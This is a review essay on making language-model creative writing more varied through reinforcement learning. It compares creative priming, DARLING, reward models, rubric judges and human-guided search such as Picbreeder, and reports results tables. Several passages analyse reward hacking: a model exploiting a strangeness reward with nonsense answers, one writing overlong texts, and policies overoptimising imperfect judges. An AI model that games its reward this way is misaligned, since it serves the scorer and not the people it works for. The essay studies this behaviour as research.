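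One test request was for the first thing a time traveller notices on arriving in a new era. The untrained model described a shimmering sky and floating platforms. The primer's advice was to focus on a single object that shouldn't exist in that era and to ask how old and new technology could produce it. Given this advice, the response model described an obsidian tablet carved with hieroglyphs, with pulsing strands of metal in its cracks. A judge scored the answer 100 out of 100 for quality.

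But the primer also contained an example, a hand-carved wooden tablet glowing with blue light, and the response model described more or less the same tablet in stone. Similarly, when the request was for a dad joke, the primer's example was about someone who tried to build a time machine and only invented a better way to organise a to-do list. In the answer, someone tries to paint a wall and reports that "the only thing I painted was my face." This joke scored highest on quality times deviation of all the jokes from creative priming. The instructions to the priming model forbid example content, but in both cases the primer supplied part of the work as well as the process.

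### Results on NoveltyBench

Albalak and colleagues tested the methods on the 100 open-ended requests in NoveltyBench, with 64 answers to each. They counted only answers that passed two thresholds. An answer had to beat the untrained model's average quality for that request, and its distance from the nearest of 64 answers by the untrained model had to exceed 0.2. They chose 0.2 because earlier research had found that a model's answers to the same request usually have a similarity above 0.8. A classifier then sorted the surviving answers into groups with equivalent content, and the number of groups is the last column here:

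| Method | Quality (0–100) | Distinct answers | Good, new and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 90.5 ± 1.4 | 18.1 ± 3.4 | Not applicable |
| Untrained model with untrained primer | 91.7 ± 1.1 | 20.0 ± 3.1 | 4.5 ± 1.7 |
| Diversified GRPO | 87.5 ± 1.4 | 37.1 ± 3.6 | 6.0 ± 1.6 |
| DARLING | 93.6 ± 1.2 | 20.5 ± 3.3 | 1.8 ± 1.1 |
| Creative priming | 88.2 ± 1.6 | 39.5 ± 3.3 | 16.1 ± 2.7 |
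| Diversified GRPO, with deviation | 77.3 ± 2.9 | 33.4 ± 3.2 | 7.6 ± 1.8 |
| DARLING, with deviation | 88.4 ± 1.8 | 28.1 ± 3.5 | 16.4 ± 2.8 |
| Creative priming, with deviation | 85.7 ± 1.9 | 45.3 ± 3.1 | 22.8 ± 3.1 |

(The margins are 95% intervals across requests, so they don't cover differences between one training run and another.)

Creative priming had the highest count with or without the deviation term, and its count without the term was about the same as DARLING's with it. Separating the advice from the answer seems to help. But adding deviation to DARLING's reward raised its count by 14.6, more than twice creative priming's 6.4 lead when both methods used the term. For DARLING, what the reward measured mattered more than whether it rewarded works or a process.

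The size of the lead also depends on the thresholds and the measure used. Albalak and colleagues repeated the count at every combination of thresholds and added up the results. Creative priming scored 1,003, Diversified GRPO 658 and DARLING 639, so creative priming's lead over Diversified GRPO shrank from threefold to about 50%. They then replaced the count of groups with the Vendi score, which gives partial credit for answers that are only somewhat different. This gave totals of 187 for creative priming and 169 for Diversified GRPO, a lead of about 10%.

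A larger Qwen model judged the quality of the answers, and no people rated them. Its scores depended partly on how surprising an answer was, so an unusual answer had some advantage on the quality threshold as well as the deviation threshold. Some of the scores are hard to believe. DARLING answered the time-traveller request with a bulleted analysis that included survival percentages for replanted hillsides, and the judge gave it 98.

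The test for newness is also modest. An answer passes if it is far enough from what untrained Qwen3-8B usually writes, even if its idea, such as a mysterious tablet, is familiar to science fiction readers.

The comparison favours creative priming on style. Diversified GRPO's answers averaged 23 tokens, compared with 261 for the untrained model. DARLING's averaged 410, and 86% of them used lists. Creative priming's answers averaged 141 tokens and were closest to the untrained model's in their use of common function words, so their deviation probably comes more from content than from style.

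### Does more reinforcement make models less creative?

Creative priming used 64 answers per training request and Diversified GRPO only eight, which might explain the gap. Albalak and colleagues therefore retrained Diversified GRPO, with the deviation term, using larger groups:

| Answers per request | Quality | Deviation (0–100) | Distinct answers | Good, new and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
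| 8 | 77.3 ± 2.9 | 25.6 ± 1.6 | 33.4 ± 3.2 | 7.6 ± 1.8 |
| 16 | 74.7 ± 3.1 | 26.9 ± 1.5 | 33.9 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 2.1 |
| 32 | 81.5 ± 2.4 | 28.0 ± 1.1 | 35.8 ± 2.9 | 15.3 ± 2.4 |
| 64 | 69.1 ± 3.5 | 33.5 ± 1.0 | 24.5 ± 2.6 | 9.7 ± 1.8 |

Even the best of these runs had a lower count than creative priming, so the extra answers don't explain the whole gap. Albalak and colleagues also see the drop at 64 as evidence for the paradox, because reinforcing more successful answers eventually made the system less creative.

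That reading is possible, but the count doubled before it fell, and with groups of 64 it was still slightly higher than with groups of eight. Reward hacking could explain the drop equally well. Diversified GRPO barely rewards extra quality above its threshold, so the easiest way to raise a good answer's score is to make it stranger. Even with groups of eight, one answer about the coolest unsolved problem was "primes + even numbers = infinity", which scored 11 for quality and 46 for deviation. Larger groups may have made training better at exploiting the reward for strangeness.

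Albalak and colleagues tried to correct the balance by raising the quality factor to powers of up to 2, and quality stayed between 76.5 and 80.1. But an answer well above the threshold has a quality factor near 1, so squaring it hardly changes the incentive (0.98 becomes 0.96). Raising the threshold would have been a stronger test.

DARLING's training history fits the paradox less well. With the deviation term in the reward, its count of good, new and distinct answers rose from 1.2 after two passes through the training data to 14.7 after six and 16.4 after ten. Without the term, the count never rose above 2.5. More training on rewards for finished works therefore made DARLING much more creative by this measure, provided the reward included deviation.

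### Using the primers with other models

A priming model trained with Qwen3-8B can also write advice for models that it never met in training. Albalak and colleagues tried four of them, and compared the primers with verbalized sampling, the method of asking a model for several candidates with their probabilities. They also combined the two, asking for eight candidates under each of eight primers. Every method produced 64 answers per request:

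| Response model | Distinct, no primer | Distinct, with primer | Good, new and distinct: verbalized sampling | With primer | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 32.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 6.0 | 26.8 | 6.3 | 17.9 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 32.3 | 7.6 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

These are large gains, and judged quality rose slightly for all four models when they used primers alone. For Opus, the intervals for primers and verbalized sampling overlap (10.4 ± 2.5 and 8.2 ± 1.8). The counts in the last three columns aren't comparable between models, because each model's thresholds are based on its own usual answers.

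The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from training the primer. Without primers, a model answered the same request 64 times, while with them it answered 64 requests that each contained different advice. Untrained primers might have produced some of the gain, but Albalak and colleagues tested those only with Qwen3-8B. In that test, untrained primers added just two distinct answers, which suggests that the training matters.

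### Has the paradox only moved up a level?

The priming model still learns by reinforcing its own successes. If advice about an object that shouldn't exist scores well, GRPO makes that advice and similar advice more likely. According to the paradox, the primers should then become repetitive.

This has happened to a model that writes prompts for an image generator. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, tested Promptist, which uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to rewrite users' prompts without changing the image generator. The average distance between rewritten prompts fell from 0.14 before reinforcement learning to 0.02 or 0.03 afterwards, depending on the reward, because the model kept adding similar endings. The images didn't clearly benefit, since one reward rose from 0.66 to 0.70 and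 the other fell from 0.01 to −0.05.

Yun and colleagues tried to fix this by training the prompt-writer to sample prompts from π*, the reference model's distribution weighted by exp(reward/β), instead of simply maximising reward. The prompts still became more alike during training, and a growing share of the network's neurons went inactive. The prompts stayed varied (distances of 0.29 and 0.37, with rewards at least as high) only when the researchers also periodically reset part of the network, replayed successful prompts and gave feedback at each step of writing.

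Freezing the model that produces the work is therefore not enough to prevent narrowing. Unlike Promptist, creative priming rewards variety in both the advice and the answers, much as DARLING rewards variety in jokes. Albalak and colleagues don't report a version without these variety rewards, so it's unclear from their results how much of the benefit comes from rewarding a process and how much from penalising similarity in the advice and answers.

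They did change the one factor that judges the advice on its merits. When the reward ignored deviation, a harsher rubric that only deducted points for faults cut the count of good, new and distinct answers from 16.1 to 10.4. When the reward included deviation, the count fell only from 22.8 to 21.5, well within the intervals. So the way the program scored the thinking behind the answers made little difference once it scored the answers themselves for novelty.

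In another test, they asked the models trained with Diversified GRPO and DARLING to write primers for untrained Qwen3-8B. Measured by the Vendi score, Qwen3-8B then produced the equivalent of 2.8 (Diversified GRPO) and 3.2 (DARLING) different answers per request that passed both thresholds, compared with 1.5 for untrained primers and 4.7 for trained ones. Neither model had been trained to give advice, so training on finished works had apparently taught them something general about finding unusual answers, as we would expect from Gaut's reply to the imitation argument.

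Rewarding the creative process may still be worthwhile even if a model keeps giving the same advice. That advice could help a response model find hundreds of different impossible objects, which readers might eventually tire of, but more slowly than they would tire of one repeated joke.

### What a frozen model can supply

Freezing the response model protects quality because training cannot teach it to write cryptic one-liners. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that this also sets a limit, since a primer can draw out only what the response model can already write. Thomas Sheppard, also on the Lila Sciences team, says that "true transformative creativity" probably needs a further breakthrough.

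One alternative is to train the image generator together with a language model that rewrites its prompts, as *PromptRL* (2026) describes. The varied prompts widen the range of images the generator produces during training, and the rewards for those images improve both models. The generator can then gain new abilities, but training again rewards finished works.

There is some human evidence that rewarding a plan can improve the writing that follows. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a model to plan the next chapter of a novel while a frozen copy wrote the text. They used 30 books published in or after 2024, with 1,004 chapters for training. The reward depends on how much a plan helps the frozen model predict the chapter that the novelist actually wrote:

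improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If a plan lowers it from 20.0 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5%. An improvement of at least 2% earns a reward of 1, at least 1% earns 0.9, at least 0.05% earns 0.5, and anything less earns nothing. Before training, plans from the larger model tested made predictions very slightly worse on average.

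People who compared chapters in pairs preferred the ones written from trained plans on almost every criterion, especially in science fiction and fantasy. Gurung and Lapata have the human judgements of quality that creative priming lacks, but they weren't trying to make the chapters more varied. Their reward favours plans that lead towards one existing chapter, so a plan for an equally good chapter that the novelist never thought of could get no reward.

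## The view that a better judge of quality is what is missing

Under Gurung and Lapata's reward, the only good way to continue a novel was the one the novelist had chosen. Researchers who want better judges think most creative rewards have a milder form of this fault. A crude reward gives higher scores to the kinds of work it can identify as good, so training removes the other kinds, including good examples. If a judge marks down every dark limerick, training removes the brilliant ones along with the bad ones.

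A judge that recognised many kinds of good work would give a good dark limerick and an equally good happy sonnet the same score. Under the formula for the best policy, the odds of one relative to the other would then stay as they were before training, and reinforcement learning could improve the writing without favouring either kind. However, the studies behind this view were mostly designed to raise quality, and they offer little evidence about variety.

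### One score, learned from comparisons

The usual reward model turns people's comparisons into a single score for each text, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r is a text's score. If joke A scores 2 and joke B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The training loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reader chose A and 1.31 if the reader chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

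A reward model of this type can be accurate about average taste and still cause narrowing. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a happy sonnet to a dark limerick and 40% prefer the limerick. The formula then gives the sonnet a score higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the language model was equally likely to write either poem before training and β is 0.04, training that fully optimizes the objective makes the odds about 25,000 to 1 for the sonnet. The odds would match the readers' 60–40 split only if β were 1.

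### Checking the rules as well as the writing

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second signal to this kind of score. Its opening example is a request for an advertising slogan that starts with "X" and has at most 15 words. A slogan that follows the rules scores 8.9 for writing quality and one that breaks them scores 9.0, so training on quality alone would favour the wrong one.

They trained a writing reward model on 200,000 pairs that people had compared. A separate language model lists the constraints in each request and passes a text only if it meets all of them. The obvious way to combine the two signals is to average them, but a beautiful text that breaks the rules can then still beat the group's average and get reinforced. RLMR instead subtracts a penalty from every text that fails the check, and it makes the penalty large enough to put all of them below the average:

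penalty = (n × (highest failing score + margin) − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of texts in the group and k is the number that fail. Suppose three slogans score 9, 8 and 2, the one scoring 8 breaks a rule, and the margin is 1. The penalty is (3 × 9 − 19)/2 = 4, which lowers the failing slogan's score to 4 and the group's average to 5. Only the slogan scoring 9 now has a positive advantage.

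These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Training | Writing quality (WritingBench) | Wins against a strong reference answer (WriteEval) | Instructions followed (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.93% | 83.36% |
| Writing reward only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 80.41% |
| Constraint checks only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 82.77% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 86.65% |

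The model trained on the writing reward alone got the highest reward scores during training, but its texts grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average and it became worse at following instructions. Liao and colleagues reasonably call this reward hacking.

Language models judged both writing benchmarks, but human experts also compared the outputs. The abstract reports a 72.75% win rate for RLMR with these raters. The results section, which covers 200 prompts, gives lower win rates of 45.5% against the writing-only model and 33.5% against the averaging method. Raters could declare a tie, so RLMR may still have won more often than it lost.

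Liao and colleagues tested how good the slogans were and whether they followed the rules, but not how varied they were. Their checks also don't help the reward model recognise more kinds of good writing. Among slogans that follow the rules, training still reinforces some over others according to the same single score.

### A judge that reasons before it decides

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an analysis of two texts before choosing between them. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, built one for stories, on the grounds that a bare number can't capture the many ways in which a story succeeds or fails. (They are not the team behind DARLING or DMPO.)

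Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of stories but gave only their verdicts, so Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the missing reasoning. Gemini judged every pair twice, with the order of the stories swapped the second time. The researchers kept the reasoning only when both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. They then trained the judge to imitate the roughly 1,400 examples that remained.

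They then improved the judge with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The training pairs were the screenwriters' remaining comparisons and extra pairs on which several language models agreed. Confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers counted 1.5 times as much as normal, and confident correct answers counted half as much. On 500 new pairs, the largest version agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model of the same size agreed 54.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Claude 4 Sonnet, without special training, agreed 62.0% of the time.

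To train a story-writing model, they picked one story at random from each group as a reference. Every other story got +1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. People then compared the resulting stories with those of other models on 300 prompts:

| Opponent | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Standard GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
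| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The result in the second row reflects other changes to training as well as the change of judge. When the researchers changed only the judge, the generative version still won 62.7% of the time. This is good evidence that a judge closer to expert taste produces stories people like better, although the Bradley–Terry judge was a weak baseline.

Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the stories became more or less varied. The task also left limited room for variety, because each prompt supplied the background, the characters and an outline of the events. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judge reflects the tastes of the people who labelled its training data. A judge could match the judgments of a small group of screenwriters perfectly and still give low scores to stories that other readers love.

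### A rubric, one item at a time

A rubric breaks quality into separate questions, such as whether the plot makes sense or the dialogue sounds natural. In the simplest design, a judge reads a story with the whole rubric and returns one score. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that this reward rose steadily during training while the stories stopped improving.

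Their alternative assumes that a model can recognise a good story more easily than it can write one. A frozen copy of the model compares the stories in each group in pairs, one criterion at a time, and a story's reward for each criterion is the share of the other stories it beats. Training starts with one criterion, whether the story fits the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest.

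At step 250, for example, the criteria are fit to the prompt, plot and character, with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. In a group of eight, a story that beats six of the other seven on fit, three on plot and five on character gets

¼ × 6/7 + ¼ × 3/7 + ½ × 5/7 = 0.68

Motwani and colleagues also show why separate questions help. In a close comparison, an overall verdict that weights 13 criteria equally carries only 1/169 as much information about plot as a direct question about plot.

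They trained Qwen3-4B on 200 prompts and had GPT-5.2 compare its stories with those of the original model:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Whole rubric, scores | 57.5% |
| Criteria added gradually, scores | 55.7% |
| Whole rubric, comparisons | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually, comparisons (full method) | 73.9% |
| Full method with a bonus for unusual stories | 60.0% |

Most of the improvement came from switching from scores to comparisons. The order of the criteria didn't seem to matter, since three random orders did at least as well as the planned one.

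In the human evaluation, three professionals each judged 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time overall and 66.5% for creativity. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. These judgments are stronger evidence of better writing than the language-model scores, which conflicted in places. For instance, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the trained model's story in 59.2% of direct comparisons but gave that model a slightly lower rubric score than the original (40.0 against 40.8).

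This study comes closer than the others here to measuring variety. The policy's entropy at the end of training was 93% of its starting value, compared with 73% under the fixed rubric, and the stories repeated fewer phrases than the original model's. But entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next word, and the repetition score measures only repeated wording. A model could do well on both while writing every user a story about the same character. The researchers didn't compare several stories written for the same prompt.

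Comparisons can also exaggerate a small bias. Suppose a group has four lighthouse stories and four others of equal merit, and the judge always slightly prefers the lighthouse stories. Each lighthouse story beats all four of the others and, on average, half of the other lighthouse stories, for a reward of 0.79. The other stories average 0.21. An overwhelming preference would produce the same gap, because the reward counts wins and ignores their margins.

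These designs apply the same criteria to every kind of story. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead have the judge write new criteria for each request, because a long narrative needs planning and a short piece may need spontaneity. Their reward combines terms for structure and length with the judge's choice between the new text and a baseline text. Writing criteria for each request brings the judge closer to recognising many kinds of good work, but those criteria may still favour one way of fulfilling the request.

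### Rewarding the model's own confidence

Another group of methods uses no judge. Researchers in mathematics had found that a model can improve when trained with its own confidence as the reward. For each token (a word or part of a word), the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to it. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, tried this on writing and found that it pushed models towards formulaic text, a failure they call triviality bias.

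The cause is easy to see with a single choice. Suppose a frozen model that has learned from good writing is naming a lighthouse keeper:

| Name | Probability before learning from good writing | Probability after | Confidence reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Marguerite | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.20 | +0.41 |
| Odo | 0.3 | 0.1 | −2.30 | −4.97 |

A policy that uses the three names in the proportions of the third column has an average confidence reward of −0.90. One that always writes "Elias" gets −0.51. The average weights each name's reward by how often the policy uses that name, so it is highest when the policy always uses the name with the largest reward.

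The corrected reward is the method that gives the paper its title, TCER for short. It adds credit for words that became more likely when the model learned from good writing:

reward = log p_after + 3 × (1 − p_after)² × log(p_after / p_before)

The squared factor shrinks the correction for words that are already very likely. In the example, "Marguerite" became three times as likely, so it now has the highest reward. "Elias" gets no correction because its probability didn't change.

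Language models scored the results. On literature and arts prompts, a model called DeepWriter-8B scored 70.6 before reinforcement learning, 69.6 after training on plain confidence and 74.2 after TCER. Entropy also fell more slowly with TCER than with plain confidence. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how much the finished texts differed from one another.

The correction doesn't remove the cause of the collapse. Both copies of the model that supply the probabilities stay frozen, so each word in a given context still has a fixed reward, and the best policy for that choice is now to write "Marguerite" every time. TCER shifts the model towards a less predictable word, and entropy falls more slowly, which may give developers more time to stop training before that word dominates.

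### Pressing too hard on an imperfect judge

Even a good judge makes mistakes, and training reinforces outputs that exploit them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its scores, then optimised against the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

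Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. When a program writes n drafts and keeps the one that the small model scores highest, the true gain fits the formula

gain = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 drafts. By d = 5, the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve with log d in place of the last d. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or softened the fall, and a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

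Supporters of better judges can take some comfort from this, since a better judge allows more training before quality drops. But the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that training may use. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth, smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted closely. Ignoring constants, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by only about 25%.

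A better judge also raises the sensible KL budget from about 8 to 12.6. A budget of 8 is enough for a policy to restrict itself to the top 1 in 3,000 of the reference model's outputs, and a budget of 12.6 to the top 1 in 300,000. That smaller set may still include many kinds of story, but the better judge makes it worthwhile to be more selective, which doesn't obviously favour variety.

Motwani and colleagues reply that the reward criteria can change during training. When they trained on a single criterion, stories kept improving on that criterion, but overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Their method therefore adds a new criterion at about that point, and the model kept improving past step 1,000. Adding a KL penalty, the usual restraint, cut the model's win rate from 73.9% to 50.5%, which in this case removed nearly all the benefit. However, they added the last criterion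 at step 1,200 and ended training at step 1,300, so the experiment doesn't show whether quality declines again when there are no more criteria to add.

### A perfect score for each work

Even if a judge could give every story exactly the score it deserved, the reward would still apply to one story at a time. A model that always told the same excellent story would get the same reward as one that told ten different stories of equal merit. Dymetman found the same for correct answers to a maths problem.

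A perfect judge would not favour one of two equally good stories, but two stories would rarely get exactly the same score. If mysteries really were slightly better than romances on average, a low β would turn that small advantage into a large preference for mysteries, so accurate scores would leave readers who wanted a romance worse off.

The analysis in *Rubric Curriculum RL* contains the same limitation. Motwani and colleagues work out how much quality improves if a model writes two drafts and lets the judge choose:

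gain = average quality gap between drafts × judge's advantage over chance

If two drafts differ in quality by 0.2 on average and the judge finds the better one 75% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.05. The researchers call the first factor "quality diversity", but it only measures differences in how good the drafts are. It is zero for eight copies of one excellent story and also for eight completely different stories that are equally good. The average reward in a group is also the same in both cases, because every win for one story is a loss for another.

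A better judge could still help a method such as DARLING, which rewards both quality and variety. But the two goals may conflict. When Motwani and colleagues added their bonus for unusual stories, the win rate fell from 73.9% to 60.0%, although the score on another writing benchmark rose slightly.

Having the judge rate originality doesn't solve the problem either. The last of the 13 criteria is whether a story has fresh ideas, but the judge has no record of what the model wrote for anyone else, so it would rate a story just as fresh the hundredth time the model wrote it.

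## The view that people must stay in the loop

A person who has read 99 lighthouse stories will notice that the hundredth is nothing new, while an automated judge that scores one story at a time will not. Some researchers therefore want people to keep steering creative work while it is under way. People could rate finished works so that developers can average the ratings into a reward, choose at each step which work to develop next, or write alongside a model that has finished training. The argument for human involvement relies mostly on step-by-step choice, because it lets each person follow their own taste.

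### Averaged votes or separate paths

Suppose two people rate three pictures out of 10. One gives a strange face 9 and a butterfly 1, the other gives the face 1 and the butterfly 9, and both give a grey landscape 6. The landscape has the highest average, so a system that follows the average keeps the one picture neither person would have picked. If each person continues with their own favourite, both the face and the butterfly are kept. Averaging removes individual taste even when the raters share no bias, and a shared bias, such as typicality bias, would narrow the results further.

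The Living Image Project, an early website for evolving pictures, averaged its users' tastes by vote. Each visitor could vote up to 25 times a day, and after 300 votes the program bred the next generation from the favourites. In 14 months, 8,346 votes produced only 25 generations. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) add in *Picbreeder* that such a system struggles to reach a recognisable picture because the voters can't coordinate.

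Their own website, Picbreeder, opened in 2007 and let each user evolve pictures separately. It used interactive evolution, in which a program proposes candidates and a person selects the parents of the next generation. Each picture came from a small network of mathematical functions that took a point's position and its distance from the centre and returned a colour. A user saw 15 pictures and selected one or more. The program then made 15 new ones by randomly changing the selected networks, sometimes adding functions so that the pictures could become more complex. Users published the results they liked.

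Anyone can then "branch" a published picture, which starts a new line of evolution from it and leaves the original on the site. Two users who want to evolve the same picture in different directions can therefore both do so.

By August 2010, the site had more than 7,500 published pictures, and 88.1% of them were branches of earlier ones. Users evolved a picture for about 20 generations on average before publishing it, but the average picture had 151 generations in total, including those of the pictures it branched from. A person working alone usually tires after 10 to 20 generations, and only 2% of the site's top-rated pictures had taken 20 or fewer. However, a picture's total generations had a correlation of only 0.09 with its average rating.

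### The ancestors of a skull

One of the best-known Picbreeder images is a skull that took 74 generations to evolve. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, trace its ancestors, which include pictures resembling a crescent, a donut and a dish. Nobody looking for a skull would have kept the donut, but users selected these pictures because they liked them.

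Woolley and Stanley then tried to find the skull again by aiming for it. They made it and five other Picbreeder images the targets of an automatic search that used the same kind of network and the same evolutionary algorithm. The reward was resemblance to the target, measured from the brightness of each pixel and the contrast between neighbouring pixels. The search had 150 candidates per generation, ten times as many as a Picbreeder user, and up to 30,000 generations. It made 20 attempts at each target:

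| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of resemblance would not have helped. The eye's early ancestors look nothing like an eye, so a more accurate measure would have penalised them more. Even when the searches succeeded, their networks for the two easiest targets were two to four times as large as the originals. The search had matched each target piece by piece instead of finding a simple structure that produced the whole.

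This is good evidence against rewarding resemblance to a known work, but it doesn't show that people are necessary. Picbreeder's users only had to find something they liked, whereas the search had to find one particular picture. Woolley and Stanley say even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch. Automatic methods have also improved. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which quality-diversity search helped with such targets. Another method worked well when the researchers fixed the network's structure in advance and adjusted only its connections.

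### Replacing the users with a model

Earle and colleagues tested more directly whether people are needed, by rebuilding Picbreeder and having Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the pictures. The model saw 15 pictures at a time, could use the same controls as the original users, and was given a brief description of the site but no other goal. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions and produced 2,000 published pictures.

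To measure variety, they selected 100 pictures that were as different from one another as possible, then calculated how far from these representatives one had to go to include every picture in the archive. A larger distance means a more varied archive. They did this for the pictures themselves and for captions that a model wrote. They also scored how well the archive covered a list of 1,824 everyday objects:

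| Who chose | Variety of pictures | Variety of captions | Coverage of everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder's users | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |
| Gemini | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
| Gemini with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |

Gemini's choices made the pictures more recognisable than random choice did, but hardly more varied. Its archives contained dozens of minor variations on the same form, such as a fox or a fishbone, because it kept choosing the same pictures to branch from. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse. Both people and Gemini evolved a car, but people got there from a face, an eye and a frog, while Gemini started from an abstract bird and went through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

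One weakness of the comparison is that Picbreeder had hundreds of users, while Gemini was in effect one user returning 2,000 times. Earle and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding to the prompt a personality drawn from up to 1,000 descriptions. This closed most of the gap in variety, but 10% to 20% of the pictures in those archives were noisy grey patterns that meant nothing to a human viewer, and these probably inflated the caption score. People's choices seem to have contributed something that Gemini's didn't, but some of the difference may come from having many tastes instead of one.

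### Asking people what counts as different

People can also help an automatic search without choosing its direction. Quality-diversity methods such as MAP-Elites need someone to specify the dimensions along which works should vary. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn these dimensions from judgements of similarity:

1. Show a person three works and ask which of the last two is more like the first.
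2. Train a program to describe each work with a few numbers, so that works people consider similar get similar numbers.
3. Use the numbers as the dimensions of the archive and search for good works in every part of it.
4. Ask about some of the new works, retrain the program and continue the search.

For each answer, the training loss is

max(0, m + distance to the more similar work − distance to the other)

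where m is a margin. Suppose a reader thinks the joke about coffee getting mugged is more like the depresso joke than like the one about cold brew's gap year. If the program currently places depresso at a distance of 2 and the gap-year joke at a distance of 1, and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 1.5. Swapping the two distances would reduce it to zero.

The fourth step matters because early works are often poor, and the differences among poor works may not be the ones that matter among good ones. On a robot-arm task, the full method scored 72.5 for the quality and range of everything it found, compared with 54.5 when it learned the dimensions only once at the start. A search given the true dimensions scored 74.8. In this test, a program rather than people answered the similarity questions, using the arm's actual position.

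In the creative test, Ding and colleagues searched for varied images that Stable Diffusion could make from the same prompt. They took similarity judgements from DreamSim, a model trained on human judgements, instead of asking people. The images were further apart than the best-matching images from ordinary sampling (0.517 against 0.405), but some gain was to be expected because DreamSim also measured that distance. A blind comparison by 50 people is better evidence. They judged the new method's images more diverse 66.7% of the time and the ordinary ones 24.8%, and preferred the new images by 58.4% to 31.9%.

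*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes much the same idea and also combines it with MAP-Elites. On a standard set of test problems, dimensions learned from feedback matched what people wanted better than those learned from data alone.

Both methods still pool people's answers, so a kind of story can lose its place in the archive if most people can't tell it from another kind. This is milder than averaging people's preferences, because no kind loses its place just for being unpopular.

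### What human attention costs

The Living Image Project took 14 months to collect the number of votes that a GRPO run with 64 outputs per prompt would need for 130 prompts. Branching spreads the work among more people but doesn't make any of them faster, and Picbreeder had trouble keeping users. It had more than 85,000 visits in three years but only about 500 registered users. Ten of them published more than half of the top-rated pictures, and one person published over 2,500 pictures, about a third of the collection. A system that relies on human taste may therefore depend on only a few people.

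Early choices also limit later ones. Woolley and Stanley describe how an early preference, such as one for left-right symmetry, shapes every picture that descends from that choice. They regard this as a strength, since symmetry is useful for evolving faces and butterflies, but it also makes some pictures harder to reach. Picbreeder's creators had evolved 827 of the pictures on the site, partly to get it started. Their influence can't have been overwhelming, because the ten most common tags, including "Face", "Eye" and "Alien", covered only 14% of the pictures.

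Promoting only top-rated pictures could also have narrowed the collection. Most top-rated pictures had parents that weren't top-rated, even though top-rated pictures had about four times as many top-rated offspring as the average picture. The site kept every published picture and displayed some at random, so people could still find the unpopular ones.

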